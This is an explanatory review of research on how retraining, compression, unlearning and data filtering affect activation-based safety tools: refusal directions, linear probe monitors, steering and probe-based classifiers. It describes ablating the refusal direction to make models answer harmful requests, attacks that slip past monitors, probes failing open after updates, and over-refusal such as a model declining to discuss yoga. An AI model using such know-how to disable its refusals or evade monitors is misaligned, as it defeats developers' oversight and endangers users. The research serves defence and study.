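# How removing or altering a model's internal representations affects the safety measures that depend on them

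## What does it mean for a safety measure to depend on a model's internal representations?

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations. Developers can record activations while the model runs, or alter them before the next layer uses them, and several safety measures depend on this access. For example, a monitor can flag a request whose activations resemble those of known harmful requests, and a developer can alter activations so that the model answers more cautiously. A chat model's trained habit of declining harmful requests also depends on information in its activations, even when no developer reads or changes them.

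Such measures rely on a concept like harmfulness or toxicity having a stable form inside the model. But developers often retrain models on new data or compress them to save money, and they sometimes try to delete dangerous knowledge from them. These changes also alter the activations. Whether a change breaks a particular safety measure has to be tested empirically, and depends on exactly what the measure reads.

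### Activations and directions

In a transformer, the architecture behind today's chat models, each token starts as a fixed vector, and every layer adds to it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes the two additions: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and most of the safety research discussed here takes its activations from it. Researchers often use the activation at a request's last token because attention allows it to reflect the whole request.

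An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, where d is often several thousand. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. Researchers work on the assumption that many concepts correspond to directions, so that the more harmful a request is, the further its activations lie along one particular direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version of this idea (every feature a network uses is a direction) from a weak one (some are). The strong version is false because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for instance. The weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and test set. On that view, a "harmfulness direction" is measured on one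 version of one model, and the next version may not have the same one.

The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues needed only 128 training requests of each kind.

### Reading and moving a concept

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's numbers and compares it with a threshold. With weights w, activation x and threshold T, the rule is:

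flag x if w·x ≥ T

Here the dot product w·x multiplies each number in x by the matching weight in w and adds up the results. Training a probe means choosing w using activations with known labels. The developer then sets T according to how many false alarms are tolerable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they cost less than the usual alternative, a text monitor, which is a second language model that reads the conversation. A monitor comparable in ability to the first model can double the cost, while a probe reuses activations that the first model computes anyway.

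A probe depends on the particular model whose activations it was trained on, whereas a developer can keep a text monitor after replacing the model it watches. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes an "implicit contract" that the representation stays stable through updates. A frozen probe, which is trained on one version of a model and used unchanged on a later one, relies on that stability. A refitted probe is trained afresh on the changed model, so it does not rely on that stability, and researchers use it to test whether the signal is still there.

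Steering changes activations instead of reading them. In the additive form that *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) sets out, the developer replaces x with x + αv while the model runs, where v is a steering direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The weights, the model's permanent parameters, stay as they were. Projecting out is the more drastic intervention:

x' = x − (v·x)v

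The quantity v·x is how far x extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v from x. Since v has length one, v·x' = v·x − v·x = 0. The part of x at right angles to v is unchanged.

Many of these tools aim to support refusal. Safety training teaches a chat model to decline certain requests. Arditi and colleagues traced this behaviour in 13 open models to a refusal direction, whose presence makes the model decline. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several such directions with a large shared component. The harmfulness representation, the internal signal that a request is harmful, is distinct from these directions, and a model can comply even when that signal is present.

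### Changing the model itself

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as a customer's support tickets. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small low-rank addition to them. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 addition to it has about 131,000 trained numbers. Even this small addition changes what the layer adds to the residual stream. Compression changes the weights to save memory and make the model faster. Quantisation stores them at lower numerical precision, and pruning sets some of them to zero.

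Pruning can also be a safety measure. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruning the weights that generate harmful answers, which impaired the model's ability to give those answers but left the underlying knowledge in place. Data filtering removes harmful text from the corpus before the model's initial training.

Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) contrasts it with safety training, which leaves the capability in place and teaches the model when to use it. Unlearning is meant to remove the capability for every user. Some methods train the model to give the unwanted text a low probability, while others change the model's activations directly. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes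 representation misdirection, which trains the model so that its activations on dangerous text are close to a fixed random vector. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) summarises circuit breakers as training harmful activations to be at right angles to the original ones. A probe whose weights pointed along the old activation would then score zero on the new one.

### The hypothesis

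One safety measure might disable another. If a monitor works by reading a concept in the model's internal representations, and an unlearning method removes that concept, the monitor has nothing left to read. Barez and colleagues warned in January 2025 that "removing dual-use knowledge can create blind spots in the model's safety mechanisms". In their example, a model loses its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities and so can no longer recognise and avoid similar ones in new settings. Their paper does not test this argument experimentally.

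The hypothesis also depends on three premises. First, the monitor has to read the same concept that the unlearning removes, and knowing how to culture a pathogen is not obviously the same as representing a question about pathogens as dangerous. Second, the unlearning has to actually remove that concept, but Barez and colleagues themselves report that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask a capability and leave the patterns behind it largely untouched. Third, the removal has to happen at the layer and token that the monitor reads. Any of these premises could be false, so the hypothesis needs to be tested for each pair of measures. Each test has to distinguish between several ways a measure can stop working.

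### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The average activation is (2, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The probe has weights w = (1, 0) and threshold T = 1, so its score is just the first number. It flags the harmful average, which scores 2, and lets through the harmless average, which scores 0. The table shows the results of four changes to the model.

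| Change | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Frozen probe's scores | Does a refitted probe separate the means? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 and 0 | Yes | Works |
| (a) Project out w | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | No | Erasure |
| (b) Rotate by 90° | (−1, 2) | (−1, 0) | −1 and −1 | Yes | Drift |
| (c) Shift by (−1.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (−1.5, 1) | 0.5 and −1.5 | Yes | Drift |
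| (d) Cut the link to refusal | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 and 0 | Yes | Disconnection |

In case (a), erasing w by projecting it out moves both means to the same point. No new weights can then separate them, because any weighted sum gives identical inputs the same score. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) extends this result to whole classes of activations. It proves that when two classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss (a family that includes the usual training objectives). The converse also holds.

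Equal means guarantee full erasure only in this toy example, where the classes differ in nothing else. If half the harmful requests were at (0, 0), half at (0, 2), and every harmless one at (0, 1), the means would still be equal, but a classifier that measures distance from (0, 1) would separate the two groups perfectly. Equal means can also fail to erase information in practice. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the LEACE method to numerical representations of hospital chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, but the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The strength of an erasure claim therefore depends on which refitted probes failed to recover the information, and a careful experiment includes nonlinear probes.

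**Drift.** After the rotation in case (b), the frozen probe scores both means at −1 and flags neither. The rotation loses no information, so a refitted probe with weights (0, 1) and threshold 1 scores them at 2 and 0, as before. Old steering vectors fail for the same reason. In the original model, adding (2, 0) moved the harmless mean to the harmful mean. Now it moves the harmless mean from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), while the new harmful mean is at (−1, 2).

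A model's internal representations can change without affecting its behaviour. If training rotates the activations and adjusts the next layer's weights to match, the model gives the same answers, but external tools that haven't been retrained still read the old directions. Duan found that retraining probes after fine-tuning recovered most of the performance that frozen probes had lost, which indicates drift.

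The shift in case (c) is subtler, and seeing it requires two measures of a probe, AUROC and the false-positive rate. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags at its chosen threshold. Suppose three harmful requests score 3, 2 and 1, and three harmless ones score 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. At a threshold of T = 1, the probe flags all three harmful requests and one harmless one, so the false-positive rate is 1/3.

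If every score drops by 1.5, the order doesn't change, so AUROC is still 8/9, but the probe catches only one of the three harmful requests. If every score instead rises by 1.5, the probe flags two of the three harmless ones. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, say that a guardrail fails open when its false-positive rate falls to half its original value or less, since it has become more permissive than its owner intended, and fails closed when the rate at least doubles. An AUROC check cannot detect a uniform shift in either direction. The downward shift in this toy example is easy to fix by moving the threshold from 1 to −0.5.

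Both measures are necessary even when the model stays the same. Operators want very low false-positive rates because a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the service unusable (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms. A high AUROC does not guarantee good detection under such a limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught only 64% of positive cases at a threshold meant to allow a 5% false-positive rate.

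**Disconnection.** Cases (a) to (c) concern readers outside the model. For case (d), suppose the toy model has its own refusal rule. A later layer multiplies the first number by a weight k, and the model refuses if the result is at least 1. With k = 1, it refuses the average harmful request and answers the average harmless one. If k is 0, it refuses nothing. The activations are unchanged, so the frozen probe still scores 2 and 0 and its AUROC stays the same. Steering towards refusal also fails, because adding (2, 0) changes only the first number, which is now multiplied by 0.

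Something close to this happens in real models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned chat models, 84 of which had become markedly more willing to answer harmful requests. A frozen probe at the request's last token still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in every one. A working probe shows that the activations carry the signal, but not that the model uses it or ever did, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. They also found that the probe's separation shrank in those same 84 models at the last token before the answer. Each of the three labels therefore applies only to the place where the probe was used, and one model can show different outcomes at different layers or tokens.

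## Which internal signals do refusal, steering and monitoring use?

Refusal, steering and monitoring all depend on activations, but in different ways. A monitor only needs a classifier to be able to tell the activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. Steering needs a direction that changes the model's behaviour when a developer moves activations along it. Refusal needs the model's later layers to act on the signal that a request is harmful. A change to the model can therefore break one of these measures without breaking the others.

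### The refusal direction

The standard causal evidence about refusal comes from Arditi and colleagues. A chat model receives each request inside a template, which puts a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the answer. The researchers subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at every layer and template token, which gave one candidate vector for each combination. They tested every candidate on 32 further requests of each kind and chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused refusals when added, with little other effect on the model. The choice did not depend on how well the vector separated harmful from harmless requests.

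They then ran two tests on their 13 models, which had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. In the first, they projected the direction out at every layer and token while the models answered 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before, but now they refused fewer and gave unsafe answers. In the second, they added the vector at a single layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

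Removing the direction changed little besides refusal. In the largest model of each family, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. TruthfulQA, which asks about misinformation and conspiracy theories, was an exception, and scores on it fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Refusal in these models is fragile because it depends on a narrow signal. A model that loses the signal still does well on ordinary capability tests, so a developer who runs only those tests would not notice the loss. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for larger proprietary ones.

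Later work disputes that refusal depends on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* divides refusals into 11 categories and computes a direction for each. Refusals on safety or policy grounds have similar directions, while the directions for refusals due to a lack of ability or a vague request are less similar. Yet steering along any of the 11 produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The categories seem to share one control and differ mainly in the style of the refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that there are cones of directions (all the weighted sums of a few basic directions, with no negative weights) that can each mediate refusal. If so, a change to the model that damages one measured direction may weaken refusal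 without ending it.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals

Arditi and colleagues did not determine what their direction represents, but suggested it might be "harm" or "danger". Their method can't settle this, because a well-trained model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The difference between its average activations on the two kinds of request therefore reflects both the harmfulness of the request and the decision to refuse.

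In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's request follow whether the request is harmful, while activations at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, follow whether the model is about to answer or refuse. They distinguished the two signals by using harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. When the model went on to answer a harmful request, its activations at the first position were close to those for other harmful requests, but at the second they were close to those for harmless requests that it answered.

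Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so these refusals don't show that the two directions differ. The researchers therefore designed a test in which a model that judged a request harmful would give the opposite answer to one that was refusing. After a harmless request, they asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

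A reader of the LessWrong post *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may be shallow and may work by directly eliciting words of refusal. The objection weakens the claim that this direction represents a decision to decline, but the two directions still had opposite effects on the same question. The post also reports that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. This matters for unlearning, which usually targets one category, such as biological weapons.

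*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested the split between harm detection and refusal on more models, most of them small (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters). Some were public versions from which other people had already removed the refusal direction. Probes fitted to those versions detected harmful requests about as well as probes fitted to the originals, with AUROC differing by at most 0.003. In the original chat models, the direction that best detected harm across the request's tokens was about 73° from the refusal direction, compared with 90° for two unrelated directions.

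The relationship between the refusal and harmfulness directions also changes with depth. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured their cosine similarity (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles) at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The similarity peaked around layer 12 and fell from about layer 20. Projecting out the refusal direction at layer 12 will therefore also remove much of the harmfulness signal, while doing so at layer 27 would remove little of it.

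Chua and colleagues also examined the model's activations while it was writing its answer. When a disguised harmful request produced little or no harmfulness signal at the prompt, the signal often appeared once the model was generating harmful text, too late to stop the answer. In one group of disguised requests, the refusal direction was active at the prompt but the model still complied, so a high reading on that direction does not guarantee a refusal.

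They then used LoRA to train the model so that harmful requests activate both directions together. Across four kinds of attack, this cut the average success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B. They had to keep remeasuring the directions during training because the fine-tuning was moving them.

Refusal can therefore fail because the harmfulness signal is missing or because the link from harmfulness to refusal breaks. Only the first failure affects a monitor that reads harmfulness at the request's own tokens. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activations fall into. On harmful requests that use persuasion to get past Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier model. But Llama Guard 3 did better in Llorente-Saguer's comparison on plainly worded requests,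 where, at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 93% of harmful requests and Latent Guard caught 58%.

### Steering needs a concept that stands apart

The refusal experiments steer the whole residual stream. Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models answer more truthfully, is more selective. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and each output their own vector. The method has three steps:

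1. Collect examples with and without the concept, such as true and false answers, and train a separate linear probe on each head's output.
2. Rank the heads by how accurate their probes are on held-out examples, and keep the best few dozen.
3. While the model generates text, shift the output of each chosen head along its probe's direction and leave the other heads alone.

For a chosen head h, the shift is:

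x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the head's direction, σ is the standard deviation of the head's usual outputs along θ, and α is the strength. Multiplying by σ puts α in units of standard deviations, so the same α suits heads whose outputs differ in size.

The method needs a well-separated concept for two reasons. First, if no head separates toxic from harmless text, the ranking in step 2 is mostly noise and the developer shifts arbitrary heads. Second, if the concept's direction overlaps with others, the shift also moves activations along those directions. Let v be a unit direction for toxicity and u one for some useful property, with cosine similarity c. Adding αv to an activation changes its component along u by αc. With α = 10, that component changes by 1 if c = 0.1 and by 6 if c = 0.6. With a large overlap, the developer has to choose between steering too weakly and damaging the output. A model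 trained on little toxic text should separate toxicity less cleanly, and researchers have tested this prediction by varying the training data.

Steering can also fail when the weights haven't changed. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request makes several models refuse less. In Qwen3-1.7B, the extra instructions seem to change the geometry of refusal. A steering vector computed without such instructions did not restore refusal when they were present, but vectors related to the instructions did. A steering vector therefore depends on the kind of prompt used to compute it as well as on the model version, which makes it the most fragile of these tools.

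### Monitoring in and near production

Monitors have weaker requirements, and companies have developed them furthest. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google DeepMind that detect cyberattacks by reading a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was long prompts, because a simple linear probe averages its score over all tokens, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains ten harmful tokens that each score 2, and the rest score 0. The average is about 0.00002, far below any sensible threshold. The team selected a design that computes a weighted average within each window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result, which in this example is 2.

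Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because a single high-scoring token can trigger one. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The table shows that the selected design avoided this problem, and also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a text monitor.

| Test data | Type of error | Simple linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
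|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless coding prompts | False alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | Misses | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
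| All test sets | Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all real requests are harmless. The paper's text says one probe beat every language model, but in its results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors (2.04% and 2.21%) than any probe (2.38% at best). The differences are small, and the error bars are wide. The main advantage of probes is cost, as the selected one is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model. Google's researchers also combined the two by having the probe decide clear cases and pass the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything.

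At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), reached similar conclusions about requests for help with biological weapons. Their starting point was a separate classifier model that adds about 25% to the cost of running the main one. They tried two replacements that reuse the main model's activations:

- **A linear probe**, which they trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts. It detected harmful requests about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the main model's size. Its running cost was close to zero (0.1% in their illustrative figures, which stand in for confidential ones).
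- **A retrained final layer**, which branches off from the main model just before its end. It slightly outperformed the classifier with the 25% overhead, at an illustrative cost of about 4%.

The probe that did best on long inputs keeps a running average. With s as the score of the current token, the update is:

new average = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × old average

The prompt's final score is the highest value the average reaches. A single odd token can raise the average only halfway to that token's score, while a run of suspicious tokens raises it quickly.

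Cunningham and colleagues also used probes as a first filter. If the filter uses C₁ of compute, the second classifier uses C₂, and the filter sends a fraction f of harmless requests to the second classifier, the average compute per harmless request is C₁ + fC₂. With a filter that uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, a second classifier as large as the main model and f = 5%, the total is 5.1% of the main model's compute, compared with 100% if the second classifier checked every request. In their tests, filtering reduced compute more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. The work was a research test, and nobody attacked the probes directly. Google's team reported on such attacks and found that its methods did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

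Monitoring systems that use probes depend on stable activations even when a text monitor backs them up. In Anthropic's arrangement, the second, more capable classifier does not receive requests that the probe scores as clearly harmless. If a model update causes the probe to score harmful requests this way, the classifier stops receiving them, and the system costs less to run.

### Does the probe read harmfulness at all?

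A probe might also reach high accuracy by detecting something that merely accompanies harm in the test data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the training datasets, but they caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two collections they had not seen.

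To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When the researchers reworded the same sentences, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process. On the original datasets, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes, usually scoring above 95%.

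When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. So the models themselves can identify harmful requests, but these probes had learned to detect an easier cue.

Llorente-Saguer's results seem to contradict this, since directions fitted on one collection of harmful requests transferred to two others with an AUROC of about 0.96. The difference may come partly from the measures, because Wang and colleagues counted correct answers at a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold. The training data also differed. In Llorente-Saguer's data, almost all the harmful training requests ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless ones did, so a classifier that checked only the final punctuation scored above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed the punctuation before fitting anything,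 but didn't test harmless sentences with exactly the same form as harmful ones, so the study doesn't rule out Wang and colleagues' explanation. Training on harmless look-alikes evidently helps, since Google trained its probes on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and the selected probe had a false-alarm rate of 6.7% on new questions of that kind.

Surface cues complicate any test of whether one safety measure disables another. A probe that relies on phrasing will keep working after unlearning has erased the model's representation of harm, because it never used that representation. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the representation had survived. The same probe may fail when users change their wording, even if the model stays the same. Testing the probe on harmless sentences with the form of harmful ones, like those used by Wang and colleagues, would reveal that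 it relies on phrasing.

### Detecting, steering and silencing

A probe may detect harmfulness accurately and still reveal little about what drives the model's behaviour. A direction detects a behaviour if activations along it predict the behaviour, steers it if adding the direction changes the behaviour, and silences it if projecting the direction out stops the behaviour. A direction that works for one of these uses may not work for the others, and only silencing tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction.

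A toy model whose activations consist of two numbers shows how the first two can succeed while the third fails. Suppose the model refuses whenever the first number is at least 1, and the second number measures how formal the wording is. Harmful requests in the training data tended to be formal, so the probe learned the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which combines both numbers.

- **Detecting:** a harmful request at (2, 0) scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and a harmless one at (0, 0) scores 0, so the probe tells them apart.
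- **Steering:** adding 2v moves the harmless request to (1.2, 1.6). Its first number is now above 1, so the model refuses.
- **Silencing:** projecting v out of the harmful request gives (2, 0) − 1.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96). The first number is still above 1, and the model refuses as before.

A large enough push along v also changes the first number, even though the model never used v itself. A developer who ran only the first two checks would therefore wrongly conclude that v controls refusal.

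Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction passed the silencing test, so the evidence for it is stronger than for most. Zhao and colleagues' causal evidence for the harmfulness direction comes from steering, so it shows that the direction can change the model's judgement but not that the model needs it. Llorente-Saguer found that the effect of removing the refusal direction on harm detection depends on which tokens the probe reads. Projecting the direction out of the activations changed AUROC by at most 0.01 when the probe used all the tokens of the raw request, but lowered it by 0.19 to 0.40 when the probe read only the last template token.

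A probe that fails the silencing test can still serve as a monitor, because a monitor only has to predict. But a developer can't use that probe to check that an updated model still refuses.

### Entanglement and backup features

Some defences try to preserve safety during fine-tuning by limiting changes to the part of the weights responsible for it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models. For each model, they subtracted the weights before safety training from the weights after it to find the directions of greatest change. If those directions were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should interfere with them more than useful fine-tuning does.

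The supposed safety directions seem to be ones in which any training has a large effect. After fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, researchers kept only the part of the update that lay along these directions. This made the model more harmful than keeping the part along an equal number of random directions. When they did the same after maths training, the model got better at maths. They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples. In Qwen-2.5 7B, this raised maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Removing the part of the update that lay along the supposed safety directions lowered both accuracy and harmfulness.

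Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in activations. The main directions in which activations varied across one set of harmful prompts were sometimes closer to those for maths problems than to those for a second set of harmful prompts. They conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning and that harmful and useful prompts do not occupy separate regions of activation space.

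The activation results are compatible with a refusal direction because Ponkshe and colleagues compared broad subspaces, which capture most of the variation in the activations. A single direction can control behaviour while accounting for very little of that variation. In Llorente-Saguer's models, the harmfulness direction was about 82° from the main direction of variation among harmless prompts, so a comparison of the largest directions could easily miss it. The weight results are harder to discount. They suggest that a developer can't protect refusal by freezing a "safety part" of the weights, and that ordinary fine-tuning will often disturb what refusal depends on. They also make it less likely that an update could completely erase harmfulness from a model while leaving its general ability intact.

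Redundancy makes refusal more robust than a single measured direction would suggest. In *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into many features, few of which are active at once. Roughly two-thirds of the features that proved important for refusal were inactive on the prompts where they mattered until the researchers suppressed other features. They then became active and helped sustain the refusal. The finding covers two fairly small models, and a different autoencoder might divide the activations into different features.

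Arditi and colleagues projected out the direction at every layer and token, which also cancels whatever backup features write along it, so their result is consistent with backup features existing. After a narrower intervention, at one layer or on a few features, the backups can still compensate. If silencing a direction doesn't change behaviour, then either the model never used that direction or something else replaced it. Similarly, if behaviour is unchanged after an update, the update may have done no damage, or it may have disabled the features that normally produce refusal and left the model relying on its backups. In the second case, the next update could do more harm than the first.

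## Does filtering harmful text out of pretraining make a model harder to steer?

Filtering pretraining data can affect how well a model learns the concepts that monitors and steering vectors need. It happens before the model is trained, so it cannot damage existing tools. If a model that reads little toxic text represents toxicity less distinctly, filtering could make the model less toxic at first but harder to correct afterwards. Experiments on small models mostly support this prediction. Filtering out dangerous scientific knowledge, by contrast, has given lasting protection.

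### Early evidence from toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on several versions of C4, a large corpus of web text. For each version, a classifier removed the documents it scored above some level of toxicity. The researchers measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text. They also fine-tuned each model to detect toxic and hateful text and calculated its AUROC on new examples.

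The strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus. Compared with no filtering, it cut toxic generation by 52% and lowered the detection score by 5%. An inverse filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of documents, raised toxic generation by 16% and the detection score by 1.4%.

Filtering seems to weaken detection most where toxicity is hard to spot. On Toxigen, a collection of statements about minority groups, AUROC fell only from 0.911 to 0.902. On the hardest round of DynaHate, a set of deliberately difficult examples of hate speech, it fell from 0.842 to 0.756. However, a filter that removes 39% of a corpus also removes a lot of ordinary variety, and the model trained on the filtered text also became worse at answering general questions, so the missing toxic text may explain only part of the decline.

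Self-debiasing, an older way of reducing toxic output, relies directly on what a model knows about toxicity. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, compute the probability of each possible next word twice. The usual probability is p. The other, q, comes from the same text after a preface such as "The following text contains a threat". If the preface makes a word more likely, the algorithm reduces that word's probability:

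new p ∝ p × e^(λ(p − q)) if q > p, and new p ∝ p otherwise

Suppose the preface raises a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.3. With λ = 10, the algorithm multiplies 0.1 by e^(−2), which gives about 0.014 before rescaling. At this setting, GPT-2 XL's average rate of producing six kinds of offensive text fell from 39.4% to 28.8%, with almost no loss of fluency.

Self-debiasing can't work if the model doesn't know what a threat is. Schick and colleagues therefore thought it significant that RoBERTa, whose training data probably included much more biased text than BERT's, also gained more from the method. On a test of stereotypes where 50% means no bias, RoBERTa improved by 6.7 points and two versions of BERT by 3.7 and 3.3. But RoBERTa started with more bias (65.5%, against about 60%) and still ended with more. The models also differ in size and training, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't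 test, the hypothesis that exposure to more biased text makes self-debiasing work better.

### Superposition and entanglement

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a geometric reason why filtering might make a model harder to steer. They start from superposition, the theory that a network with more features than dimensions stores them along overlapping directions. A four-dimensional space has room for only four directions at right angles to each other, so a fifth has to overlap with at least one of them. Li and colleagues propose that features that are rare in the training data overlap most. If toxicity is rare, steering along its direction also disturbs unrelated features.

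They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ·vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Each v is a feature's direction, so vᵢ·vⱼ is the cosine similarity of two features, and entanglement runs from 0 to 1. Entanglement uses the absolute value because opposite directions also interfere, as a push along one is a push backwards along the other.

Features share limited space, so making one easier to steer can make others harder to steer. For example, if the directions of three features in two dimensions are 120° apart, every pair has a cosine of −0.5 and every feature has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the directions are instead 20° apart and the third is at right angles to the line midway between them, the third feature's entanglement drops to 0.17, but the other two features' entanglement rises to 0.94.

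The Welch bound, a result from signal theory, says how small the largest entanglement can be for N directions in M dimensions:

largest E ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

For three features in two dimensions, the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, which the even arrangement achieves. For 12 features in four dimensions, it is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers with four-dimensional activations on sequences from three artificial sources. Each source produces four distinct sequences, and each sequence counts as a feature. The researchers made one source rarer than the other two by varying amounts and trained ten models on each mixture. When the source was very rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

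Even that average is far above 0.43, so training did not come close to producing the least entangled arrangement. The experiment also shows only that an underrepresented feature's entanglement falls to about the level of other features when the training data includes more examples of it. It gives no reason to expect that extra toxic data would make toxicity less entangled than an ordinary feature.

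### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

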